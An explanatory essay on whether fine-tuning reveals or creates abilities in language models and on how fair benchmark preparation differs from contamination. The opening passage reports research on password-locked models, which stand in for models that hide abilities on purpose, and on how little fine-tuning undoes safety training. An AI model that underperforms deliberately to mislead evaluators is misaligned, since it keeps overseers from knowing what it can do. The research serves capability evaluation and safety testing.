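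Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with small models, some of which had never known the task without the lock. They defined 32 simple functions that each turn four digits into four others, and trained models to apply several in a row. In the locked examples, when the password was missing, the answers treated half of the functions as if they left the digits unchanged. Some models learned all the functions first and acquired the lock later through fine-tuning, while others learned from locked examples from the start. The models locked from the start also unlocked after a small number of demonstrations, though they needed two to four times as many to reach the same score.

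If the same ratio held for the coding task, an evaluator might need 16 demonstrations instead of 4, which would hardly be an obstacle. But the ratio may well not hold. The toy models had 18 million parameters, almost 400 times fewer than the locked coding model. Their training data also paired the right answers with a simple password throughout, and a naturally hidden ability may have no such trigger.

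The larger experiments have other features that make recovery easier. In most of them, Greenblatt's team had trained the strong model on the task, then trained the locked model to give the strong model's answers whenever the password was present. The locked model therefore probably needed little further training to produce a good answer. The weak model had learned by imitating the strong one, so some of its answers were correct and RL could reward them. The team warns that real models might have neither advantage.

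These doubts matter less for abilities that a developer has tried to suppress. Developers train a model to refuse requests after it has already learned a great deal, and many attempts to make it forget dangerous knowledge also come at that stage. Greenblatt and colleagues cite several studies in which a small amount of fine-tuning undid safety training. An attacker with a model's weights would face roughly this kind of barrier, and a password lock is a reasonable stand-in for it.

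A password-locked ability is a much poorer stand-in for one that a model only half learned in pretraining. No password can show how much of a half-learned ability was already there, so researchers need other measures to separate what fine-tuning revealed from what it taught.

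## Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach a new one?

The hypothetical model that diagnosed circuits scored 22% at first and 58% after training on 1,000 similar solved problems. A critic could object that the training may have taught the model to find faults, in which case the 58% measures an ability that the evaluator added.

This is a strong objection to claims about the model itself, such as what it learned in pretraining. It is much weaker against claims about what someone with the weights could obtain. A criminal with a working exploit has no reason to care whether the model could partly write it before fine-tuning. But the distinction still affects how hard the exploit was to get. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability, one that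 the model has but doesn't normally show, with little data and computing power. Having to teach the model a new ability is a higher and more predictable barrier. If the evaluator's 1,000 training examples contain expertise that attackers lack, the fine-tuned score will overstate the risk.

Accuracy alone can't show whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught a new one. A model with a latent ability and a model without it can get the same score before training, and both may improve with more data. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how much a model has to change before its score rises.

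### A thin wrapper around an old ability

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem of not knowing what a model can do by building small models with known abilities. They built some of them with Tracr, which compiles a short program directly into a model's weights. One such model counted how often a particular letter appeared in a string. The team then fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In some of the training strings, the new letter's count equalled the old letter's count plus a fixed number, *q*. The model could get those strings right by counting the old letter and adding *q*, but this shortcut fails on ordinary strings.

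They found that fine-tuning rarely changed the original ability and usually just added a small transformation on top, which they call a wrapper. Removing a few weights or neurons could make the model use its old ability again, and a simple classifier could still read the old answer from the model's activations. When fine-tuning seemed to have erased an ability, a little more training on relevant data quickly restored it. They saw the same in language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

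Fast improvement is therefore a sign that the model is reusing something it already had, but not proof that it had the ability named in the test. A model that counts the old letter and adds *q* also improves fast, and it will keep scoring well if the test strings have the same fixed difference.

The result doesn't rule out that fine-tuning can teach a new ability. Jain and colleagues mostly studied models that already had some relevant ability, and they used only learning rates well below those of pretraining, often 10 to 1,000 times lower. Longer or more aggressive training could teach a model more.

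### How few numbers have to change?

If a model already has an ability, a very small adjustment should bring it out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) tested this by training only a small number of randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the model's score after pretraining alone and its score after ordinary fine-tuning of all its weights. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny fraction of a model with billions. The share of the gap recovered followed an S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters increased, and this held across task formats, subject areas, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

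*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, a variant of LoRA that can train far fewer numbers. Even the smallest ordinary LoRA trains about 3 million numbers on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. TinyLoRA fixes some random patterns of change to the weights in advance and trains only the strength of each pattern. Different parts of the model can share these strengths, so there may be only one number to train, although adjusting it changes many weights at once.

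Morris and colleagues used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. Training 13 parameters raised its score from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. The 13 parameters occupy 26 bytes, enough for 26 letters of plain text, which seems too little to teach a model arithmetic. They suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only needed to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions.

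Much of the 15-point gain may have come from correcting a mismatch in the prompt or answer format. In the paper's results on a wider set of mathematics tests, the same untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K, a figure taken from earlier work. Measured from that baseline, training 13 numbers added less than 4 points. The broader finding still holds, because the 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the full improvement across six tests. The model averaged 40.3% without training, 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and 55.2% when RL could change all 7.6 billion parameters.

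The smallest sufficient number of parameters depends heavily on the training method, so it doesn't measure how much of the ability was missing. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model raised its GSM8K score only to 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues think this is because a demonstration includes a lot of incidental wording, and supervised training makes the model fit all of it. In RL, the only useful information is whether each attempt was right, which is at most one bit per attempt. The model started with the same abilities in both experiments, so the difference must come from the training.

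Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters than smaller ones. All the experiments used mathematics problems, and Morris and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to fields such as science.

### Counting bits instead of parameters

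Donoway and colleagues propose a measure called excess description length (EDL), which estimates how much useful information a model absorbs from its training data. It relies on the fact that a better prediction allows a shorter code. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 1/8, that label takes 3 bits to encode. It takes 1 bit at a probability of 1/2, and half a bit at about 71%.

EDL is the number of bits needed to encode the training labels while the model is learning, minus the number the final model would need for the same quantity of new labels:

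EDL = (*ℓ*₁ + *ℓ*₂ + … + *ℓ*ₙ) − *n* × *L*_test

Here *ℓ*ᵢ is the model's loss on label *i* just before it first trains on that label, and *L*_test is the final model's average loss per label on held-out test examples.

Suppose encoding four labels takes 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits as the model learns, for a total of 5 bits. If encoding with the final model takes 0.5 bits per label, all four would take 4 × 0.5 = 2 bits, so the EDL is 5 − 2 = 3 bits.

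Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of the model. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the labels. She sends Bob each label in a code based on the model's current prediction, and they both train their copies on that label before she sends the next. After four labels, she has sent 5 bits and the copies are still identical. Four new labels would now take only 2 bits to send, so the other 3 bits have gone into making the model better at prediction.

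Memorization doesn't count as learning because the second term uses test examples. If each question has four options and the labels are random, each label takes about 2 bits to encode at the start. The model may memorize those labels, but new random labels will still take 2 bits each, so the EDL is about zero.

Two models can reach the same performance with very different EDLs. In the example above, the model has absorbed 3 bits after four labels. If the next four labels take 0.5 bits each to encode, the total stays at 3 and the average per example falls from 0.75 to 0.375. A second model might learn nothing from its first four examples, so its EDL would be zero at that point. If it takes 1,000 examples to get down to 0.5 bits per label, and the labels average 2 bits along the way, its EDL is then 1,000 × (2 − 0.5) = 1,500 bits, or 1.5 per example.

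Donoway and colleagues associate the first pattern, where EDL per example only falls as the data set grows, with bringing out an existing ability. A few examples may be enough to show the model which of its abilities to use. If asked "What is 2 + 2?", the model could reasonably reply "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one worked example shows it which kind of answer to give.

They associate an initial rise in EDL per example with teaching. For example, if a task uses 20 unfamiliar symbols and each example explains one at random, a model needs about 72 examples on average to see them all. If most test problems need several symbols, early examples don't help much, but later ones help more because they complete the set.

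*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) applied the measure to real language models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had an ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough for it to reach a large fraction of its maximum performance. Teaching a model to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

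The most convincing evidence comes from an experiment that Donoway and colleagues describe. Researchers first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, and then trained it on the target task. The information needed for the target task fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from the one associated with teaching an ability to the one associated with revealing one. Because the researchers had just taught the model the skill, they knew it had the skill and could check whether the measure was correct.

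EDL has drawbacks as a test of someone else's model. It depends on the learning rate and other training settings, so evaluators can only compare values obtained with the same settings. A model also absorbs information when it learns an unfamiliar answer format, which can look like progress on the task itself, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer. Their analysis covers supervised fine-tuning but not RL, which evaluators would most want to use when they can't write good demonstrations. Because EDL measures only how much better the model predicts, it can't distinguish understanding from a shortcut that works on both the training and test examples.

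### Twenty-nine reasoning traces

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* studies how many demonstrations an ordinary chat model needs to become a better reasoner. It describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Instruct models on as few as 29 reasoning traces, which are long worked solutions written by the model DeepSeek-R1. The 32-billion-parameter model recovered substantial reasoning performance. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models improved little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting the traces.

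One explanation is that a larger model has more capacity to learn from the traces. The researchers tested this by training a rank-1 LoRA with 0.03% as many parameters as the 32-billion-parameter model, and still saw a substantial improvement. They concluded that reasoning abilities may already be partly latent in larger models.

This is reasonable evidence about the large model, though 29 examples and 0.03% of the parameters are both more than they sound. A trace can run to thousands of tokens, so 29 traces contain far more information than 29 multiple-choice answers. The model has 32 billion parameters, so training 0.03% of them means training nearly 10 million.

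The small models' failure is harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained little or nothing from training on the traces, yet Morris and colleagues raised the same model's average on mathematics tests by almost 10 points by using RL to train just 13 parameters. An evaluator who had tried only the traces might have concluded that the model had no hidden ability, when it may just have been bad at imitating another model's long solutions.

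### Can the untrained model do it with enough attempts?

Another approach is to give the model many attempts at each problem before fine-tuning it. If it sometimes solves a problem, training it to succeed on the first attempt makes an existing ability more reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to question what RL had added to reasoning models, comparing models' pass@k scores before and after RL.

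The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The RL-trained versions did better with one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts, *k*, rose to the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, RL raised a model's pass@1 on its own training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but its pass@256 fell. Results were similar for programming and visual problems.

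Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The team took 25 GSM8K problems that the base model got right less than 5% of the time and read its successful solutions. For 24 of the problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning. A program is also unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model could solve almost every problem that the RL-trained model could.

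Yue and colleagues concluded that the RL methods of the time made models more efficient at finding solutions they could already produce, but often narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Part of the narrowing came from less varied answers, but raising the temperature of the RL-trained models to restore variety did not close the gap with the base models. Yue and colleagues also claim that the base model's answers already include the RL-trained model's lines of reasoning. This claim is less well supported than the pass@k results because it rests partly on a close analysis of only two competition problems.

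Supervised training on a stronger model's solutions gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed well ahead of its base model at every *k* tested. OpenAI's Codex-S, fine-tuned on similar programming problems, also stayed ahead of Codex, and its lead grew with the number of attempts. By this test, both kinds of supervised training expanded the range of problems the models could solve.

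*Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports evidence against the general claim about RL. Its RL-trained versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B kept a clear lead over the untrained versions as the number of attempts rose, though the lead narrowed for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers took the lasting leads as a sign that the larger models had acquired new reasoning patterns. But they stopped at 16 attempts, so their results are compatible with those of Yue and colleagues, whose base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up.

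A better reply is that the conclusion may not hold for other kinds of RL. Yue and colleagues tested open models and training recipes available in 2025. They left open whether RL on a larger scale would take a model beyond what its base model can do, and suggested that models might learn something new by exploring more widely or by interacting with an environment over many turns. Leading developers now train agents on long tasks with tools, so I am reluctant to apply the 2025 result to these agents.

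Success at large *k* also doesn't always show an ability. A language model gives almost every string of text some probability above zero, so with an astronomical number of attempts it would eventually produce a proof of anything provable. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that their base models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run. The remaining question is how many attempts to allow when deciding whether a model has an ability.

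### Why the training method doesn't settle it

Li and Liu (2026) argue in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that neither supervised fine-tuning (SFT) nor RL always reveals existing abilities or always creates new ones. People often describe SFT as imitation and RL as discovery, which would mean that SFT reveals abilities and RL creates them, but the results from Yue and colleagues point to nearly the opposite.

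They define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviors it can practically produce within a given budget for sampling, search and training. Making those behaviors more likely reveals an ability, while adding new behaviors to the set creates one.

Their argument borrows the idea of free energy from physics, where a system balances low energy against disorder. In their version, good answers have low energy, and training balances the search for them against a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. SFT defines "good" by demonstrations and RL defines it by reward. For RL, if *p* is the probability of an answer before training, *q* its probability at the optimum and *R* its reward, then for any two answers *a* and *b*

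ln(*q*ₐ / *q*_b) = ln(*p*ₐ / *p*_b) + (*R*ₐ − *R*_b) / *β*

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a model has only two possible answers to a problem, and that the wrong one is 1,000 times as likely as the right one. The right answer earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. The first term on the right is about −6.9. If *β* is 0.2, the second term is 5, and the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.1% to about 13%. If *β* is 0.1, the second term is 10 and the chance rises to about 96%. A model can therefore go from almost always failing to almost always succeeding without producing an answer that it could not have produced before.

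If *p* is zero, however, no finite reward will help. Li and Liu use this to distinguish four situations:

| Where the behavior lies | What the model does before training | What can raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| In a "basin" | Produces it reliably | SFT or RL that makes it more consistent |
| In the "tail" | Produces it occasionally over many attempts | Selecting and reinforcing the rare successes |
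| Behind a "barrier" | Rarely completes the chain of unlikely steps it needs | Search, tools, feedback on each step or interaction with an environment |
| Outside the support | Never produces it | New information or a different learning process |

SFT can create an ability if its demonstrations come from a stronger model, a search program or an expert who knows something the model doesn't. RL can create one when the training also includes search, tools or interaction that lets the model reach solutions it would rarely find by ordinary sampling. Li and Liu accept the argument that RL can create abilities, but say there must be something worthwhile for the reward to reinforce.

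I find this more useful than the contrast between imitation and discovery because it focuses on where the successful answers came from. But it doesn't provide a measurement. Li and Liu say that there is no unique way to estimate accessible support, and that its boundary changes with the budget. For example, a solution that appears once in 5,000 attempts is within reach of an attacker who can check attempts automatically, but not of someone who can try only ten times.

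### How should an evaluator read a fine-tuned score?

None of these measures can yet show how much of a fine-tuned score comes from ability the model already had and how much from what it learned, and they can disagree. Many attempts would suggest that a password-locked model can't do competition mathematics, but Greenblatt and colleagues restored the ability with a handful of demonstrations. The 29 reasoning traces and RL on 13 numbers also led to opposite conclusions about the same Qwen model.

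A large gain is easier to interpret when it comes from a small amount of training. If ten short examples take a model from 5% to 60% on varied new problems, the examples can't have taught it most of what it needed, and the evaluator can reasonably say that the model already had most of the ability. The evaluator should still check that the model isn't just learning the answer format or a shortcut. If the same gain takes 10,000 examples, the model may have learned the skill from them, or it may already have had the skill and the evaluator used an inefficient method to bring it out.

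Evaluators can learn more from a fine-tuned score if they also report scores after training on, say, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples, and the untrained model's results over many attempts. The circuit model solved 116 problems after training, and 120 without training with 20 attempts at each. If 110 of the 116 were among those 120, training mostly made the model more reliable. If only 70 were, training probably extended what the model could do, though the untrained model might solve some of the other 46 with more attempts.

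A safety evaluator can act on the score without knowing whether the training revealed the ability or taught it. If the 1,000 examples are public and the training costs a few hundred dollars, an attacker can get the same result either way. If the examples came from specialists with rare knowledge, the evaluator should repeat the training with data that an attacker could realistically obtain.

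## When is training on similar tasks fair preparation, and when does it spoil the test?

A score after fine-tuning means little unless the test problems are still new to the model. How new they are depends on how closely the training data resemble the test. An evaluator preparing a model for the hypothetical circuit benchmark could use data from any of four sources:

| Training data | In the circuit benchmark | What a higher score could reflect |
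|---|---|---|
| The test items | The 200 test faults and their answers | Memorized answers |
| The benchmark's training split | Other faults from the same collection | Skill at finding such faults, or familiarity with quirks of the collection |
| Other data in the same format | Fault reports on pumps and engines, laid out the same way | Skill at giving the expected kind of answer |
| Data on the same subject | Electronics textbooks | Knowledge of electronics |

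Researchers agree that training on the test items, known as contamination, spoils the test. But hardly anyone objects to training on electronics textbooks before an electronics test, since the test is supposed to reward knowledge of electronics.

Most of the disagreement is about whether it is fair to train on a test's training split or on data in the same format. Designers publish a training split so that people can train on it, as teams did with GLUE. But the split may share accidental clues with the test set, such as one technician's stock phrase for a blown capacitor. A training case might also be a near-copy of a test case, with one resistor value changed. Searching for exact copies of test items would not catch either problem.

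Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use "training on the test task" to mean any practice that brings knowledge of the evaluation tasks into training, and they distinguish it from contamination. Alibaba did this by mixing instructions and responses into the pretraining data of its Qwen models, and Stability AI did it by rewriting some of StableLM 2's data to look more like question answering. Google and Meta did it less directly, by using benchmark results to help choose the mix of pretraining data for Gemma and Llama 3, which a developer can do without deliberately adding any examples that look like the test.

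Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider these practices acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They object that some models have had much more of this training than others, which makes scores hard to compare.

### How much of the newer models' lead came from practice?

To find out how much this matters, they tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. They compared models trained before November 2023 with later ones, because developers began to mention such practices in their reports around then.

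Newer models often use more computing power, so the comparison had to allow for that. The team estimated each model's pretraining compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. By this rule, Llama 2 70B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, took about 8.4 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Llama 3 8B is much smaller, but Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, so it took nearly as many, about 7.2 × 10²³. The team then fitted this equation to the scores:

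*A* = *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + *θN* + *r* + *ε*

Here *A* is a model's accuracy, *C* is its pretraining compute and *r* is the score from guessing, which is 25% on MMLU. Accuracy stays at *r* until log *C* reaches *c*ₑ, then rises in a straight line with slope *α*. *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, and *ε* is noise. The aim is to estimate *θ*, which is how much more accurate a newer model is, on average, than an older one with the same compute.

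On MMLU, *θ* was about 7 percentage points, and on GSM8K it was 19. (The preprint, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), covered 53 models and put the GSM8K figure at 17.)

The team then fine-tuned every model on the same data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks. For GSM8K they used about 600,000 solved mathematics problems from two public collections. After three passes through the data, *θ* was about half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from zero. Older models gained much more than newer ones, and some that had been guessing on MMLU now scored well above chance.

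These results could be misleading if the training settings happened to suit older models. To check, the team tried five learning rates on MMLU and gave each newer model the one that worked best for it, while the older models kept the original settings. The estimate moved only from half a point in favor of the older models to half a point in favor of the newer ones.

They also checked whether the method could remove an advantage with a known cause. In the preprint, they fine-tuned a randomly chosen half of the older models for one pass on the task data. At equal compute, those models then beat the other half by about 9 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, much as newer models had beaten older ones. When the team fine-tuned both halves, the gaps shrank to about 0.5 and 1.6 points. The 2025 version instead compares older models with fine-tuned copies of themselves, with much the same result.

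This is good evidence that practice on similar tasks can produce a lead as large as the newer models had, and that equal fine-tuning can remove it. It is weaker evidence that practice produced all of that lead. If better pretraining text had taught the newer models more arithmetic, 600,000 worked problems could have taught the older models the same arithmetic, and the gap would also have closed. The team's causal analysis relies on assumptions, because nobody outside the companies can observe how much a model trained on the test task.

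### Memorized answers or a familiar format?

The newer models might also have done better on MMLU because their training data had included its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the format of two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge (grade-school science questions) and HellaSwag (common sense).

ARC Challenge and HellaSwag are usually scored with a "cloze" evaluation, in which the model sees only the question and the evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to the four possible answers. MMLU instead lists all four options in the prompt, and the model picks one. With cloze scoring, newer models had no significant lead on ARC Challenge or HellaSwag. With the options listed as in MMLU, they led by about 12 points on ARC Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. The questions were the same in both formats, so memorization is unlikely to explain these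 leads. Using cloze scoring on MMLU also cut the newer models' lead there from about 7 points to less than 1.

Newer models therefore seem to have been better at taking multiple-choice tests, without necessarily knowing more. That skill is useful to someone who wants a model to answer multiple-choice questions. But MMLU is meant to measure knowledge, and differences in test-taking skill mostly obscure differences in knowledge.

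The format can also hide some of a weak model's knowledge. All the Pythia models, which the nonprofit EleutherAI trained on a curated collection with little task-like text, scored no better than chance on MMLU. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models scored far higher than both Pythia and Meta's Llama 2. After equal fine-tuning, the three families improved with compute in nearly the same way, and none was clearly best.

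Researchers call an ability "emergent" if models show no sign of it until they reach a certain size and then improve quickly. Without task training, older models began to beat chance on MMLU at about the compute used for Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter version. After training on 64,000 examples, they did so at about the compute used for the 410-million-parameter version. So if a model scores no better than chance on multiple-choice questions about weapons, an evaluator should be slow to conclude that it doesn't know the subject.

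### Giving every model the same practice

Banning training on the test task probably won't work, because outsiders can rarely tell what a model has trained on. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare such training to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 meters above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organizers let everyone train at altitude rather than prohibiting it. For language models, the equivalent is to give each one the same fine-tuning before the test.

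Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this on a larger set of benchmarks. They fine-tuned 61 models from six families on each of 24 benchmarks that have training data, and compared the resulting 1,464 models with the original 61. For each model and benchmark, they used a parameter-efficient method for five passes over the training data, tried three learning rates, and chose the best version using separate validation questions.

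They wanted to know whether different benchmarks would then agree about which models are better. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of models and asks whether two benchmarks put them in the same order:

*τ* = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose one benchmark ranks three models Ash, Birch, Cedar, and another ranks them Ash, Cedar, Birch. They agree on two of the three pairs, since both put Ash ahead of Birch and Cedar, and disagree on the order of Birch and Cedar. Tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

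The average tau across pairs of benchmarks was 0.52 with direct evaluation and 0.76 after fine-tuning, and tau rose for 274 of the 276 pairs. If there are no ties, this means that two benchmarks ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order before fine-tuning, on average, and about 88% after. The change was larger for some benchmarks, such as NQ-Open, which asks factual questions without listing possible answers. Its average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

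Benchmarks might rank models differently because the models have different strengths, in which case making the rankings agree may not be useful, and a customer who needs mathematics should look at a mathematics benchmark. Zhang and colleagues reply that benchmarks of the same skill disagree too. In their study, the rankings from the two mathematics benchmarks had a tau of 0.55 before fine-tuning and 0.84 after. This reply is persuasive for someone who plans to fine-tune whichever model they choose, but less so for a customer who will use the model as it is.

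Another worry is that so much fine-tuning might itself create the ranking of the models. To test this, the team ranked the models before any fine-tuning by how well they predicted text from Wikipedia, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and scientific papers. All the text was written in 2025, after every model in the study had been released. For base models, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78, so the order evidently reflects differences that existed before fine-tuning. For instruction-tuned models, the average was only 0.51, probably because instruction tuning makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text while improving its benchmark scores.

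The team also asked how many separate abilities would explain 61 models' scores on 24 benchmarks. They used principal component analysis, which finds a single number per model that accounts for as much of the variation in the scores as possible, then a second number that does the same for the remaining variation, and so on. With direct evaluation, the first number accounted for 70% of the variation. After fine-tuning, it accounted for 86%, and for 93% among Qwen models alone. The first number also tended to rise with pretraining compute.

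Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that one underlying factor dominates what a model can achieve with preparation. The increase from 70% to 86% is informative because the models were the same in both cases. The 86% itself is less informative because the largest models had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and large models beat small ones at almost everything. Among ten models of similar size and quality, one factor would probably explain much less.

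The study has other limits. It tested no models with more than 14 billion parameters, so it gives no direct evidence about the much larger models that matter most in safety testing. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and only two required the model to write its own answer. The team also left out six benchmarks where fine-tuning didn't work properly, for instance because more than a fifth of the models didn't improve. Excluding them is reasonable for studying models that have all had effective practice, but the results may overstate how well the method works on a benchmark chosen at random.

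The computing required is another obstacle. In the 2025 study, fine-tuning took about 10,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips, while running the tests took about 400. Zhang and colleagues argue that evaluators can save money by running fewer benchmarks, because fine-tuning makes each one a better guide to the rest. If fine-tuning always took 25 times as much processor time as testing, one benchmark with fine-tuning would have to replace about 26 without it for an evaluator to break even. Zhang and colleagues' own lighter fine-tuning should take less time, but evaluators still might not save money overall.

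Many newer benchmarks also have no training data, and some companies don't let outsiders fine-tune their models. Zhang and colleagues blame the companies for the second problem. They recommend reporting both scores after equal fine-tuning and scores from direct evaluation, which is still the better guide to the product a customer will use.

Giving every model the same fine-tuning may not show the best each can do, because a recipe that suits one model may be poor for another. In the 2025 study, the standard learning rate lowered the scores of several newer models, including Llama 3 8B, so the team had to use a lower rate for them. An evaluator asking how dangerous one model could become should look for the best preparation for that model, even if nobody has prepared other models in the same way.

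### METR's rules against scores that are too high

Trying hard to raise a model's score makes it more likely that the score will overstate what the model can do. This matters in safety testing too, because a model's memory of the answers to an old hacking test is of little use to an attacker who faces an unfamiliar network. METR's 2024 guidelines therefore include several safeguards against inflated scores.

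The simplest rule is that developers should not train a model on solutions to the test tasks, in pretraining or fine-tuning. METR tried to write tasks whose solutions aren't on the public web, and also asks developers to filter their training data.

If evaluators suspect that a model has memorized a task anyway, METR wants specific evidence. For example, the model might quote an existing solution at length, get a high score while showing little understanding of the problem, or write a complete working program on the first try when the task normally takes rounds of testing and debugging. An unusually high score is not enough by itself, because an evaluator who wanted a model to look safe could otherwise throw out the tasks on which it looked dangerous. If the evidence is good, the evaluator removes the task and reweights the others, and may need to write replacements after removing several.

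METR uses separate development and test suites to guard against overfitting. Evaluators should expect tuning to improve the model's performance on both. But if the model does much better on the development suite than on the test suite, especially if it also fails in different ways, they have probably overfitted it to the development tasks. METR suggests also testing a less-tuned version, since overfitting can lower the test score as well as inflate the development score.

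Erratic scores are another warning sign. If a model scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on repeated runs of a ten-point task, a lucky guess might be enough for a high score, or the instructions might have two reasonable readings.

Evaluators can also abuse corrections, because they can always find reasons to discount a success. METR therefore allows changes to a task that seems too easy only if the task has a clear bug or if people who retry it find it significantly easier than before. If the total score falls significantly after evaluators remove or rerun attempts, METR also treats that as evidence of gaming.

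These rules work best against crude memorization. A model that has learned the main idea of a published solution can explain it in new words and appear to have worked it out itself. Developers can search their training data for such solutions, but outside evaluators usually can't. OpenAI, for example, was much better placed to investigate its suspicions about GPT-6 Astra's ExploitBench score than an outsider reading the model's attempts.

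### The dispute over o3 and ARC-AGI-1

The best-known argument about training on a benchmark's public tasks concerns ARC-AGI-1. François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed this benchmark to measure how well a system handles problems it hasn't seen before. It is unrelated to ARC Challenge or the Alignment Research Center. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, where a rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

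The benchmark comes with public training tasks, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reports state-of-the-art scores only on hidden tasks, to reduce the risk of overfitting and contamination (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). It keeps two hidden sets, one fully private and one "semi-private". According to *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, the organizers made the semi-private set because people wanted to test commercial models, which run on their makers' computers. Testing these models means sending the tasks to the company, and the organizers didn't want to expose the fully private set that way.

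In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the 100 semi-private tasks with 6 attempts at each, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts at each and about 172 times the compute. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year. The announcement also disclosed that OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training set. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it couldn't tell how much the training had helped.

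Critics thought this undermined the result. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* quotes the scientist Melanie Mitchell, who wrote that a solver "should not need much specific 'training'" on the domain or on individual tasks. Chollet replied that the public training set is meant for training. OpenAI staff denied making a special version of o3 for the test. They said they used the same general model for all their o3 results, and that ARC puzzles were a tiny fraction of its training data.

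There is no sign that o3 had seen the test items. One of METR's checks, adapted here, is to compare scores on public and hidden tasks. The public evaluation tasks were not a development suite in METR's sense, but anyone could have copied them into training data. On those 400 tasks, o3 scored 82.8% with 6 attempts, 7 points more than on the hidden tasks. There were so few hidden tasks that chance alone could easily produce a gap that size. By the usual definition, OpenAI had trained on the test task without contaminating the test.

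Whether the training was fair depends on what the 75.7% score is supposed to show. It soundly measures how well o3 could solve new ARC puzzles after practicing on others, but it is a poor basis for comparing o3 with GPT-4o unless GPT-4o had similar practice. Entrants in ARC Prize's own contest make a fairer comparison because they could also train on the public puzzles. A large combination of their low-compute programs had reached 81% on the private set.

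The score is harder to interpret as evidence that the model can adapt to unfamiliar tasks, which is how ARC Prize presented it. Every puzzle has its own rule, so training on similar puzzles doesn't give a model the answers, but it can teach the model which kinds of rules to expect. Mitchell proposed testing whether such systems could handle variations on particular tasks, or the same concepts outside ARC's grids. Those tests would do more to show whether the model can adapt than arguing about the word "tuned" would.

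In April 2025, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* reported that the released o3 scored 41% on the semi-private set at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, more than 20 points below the earlier version. OpenAI said it had not trained the released version directly on ARC-AGI, although ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure was likely. The drop doesn't show how much training on ARC puzzles had helped the earlier version, because the models differed in other ways. OpenAI had tuned the released o3 for chat and products, and it had less compute for each answer. At high effort, it often failed to answer at all. Any of these differences could account for much of the drop. A proper test would compare the same model, with the same compute, trained with and without the ARC puzzles.

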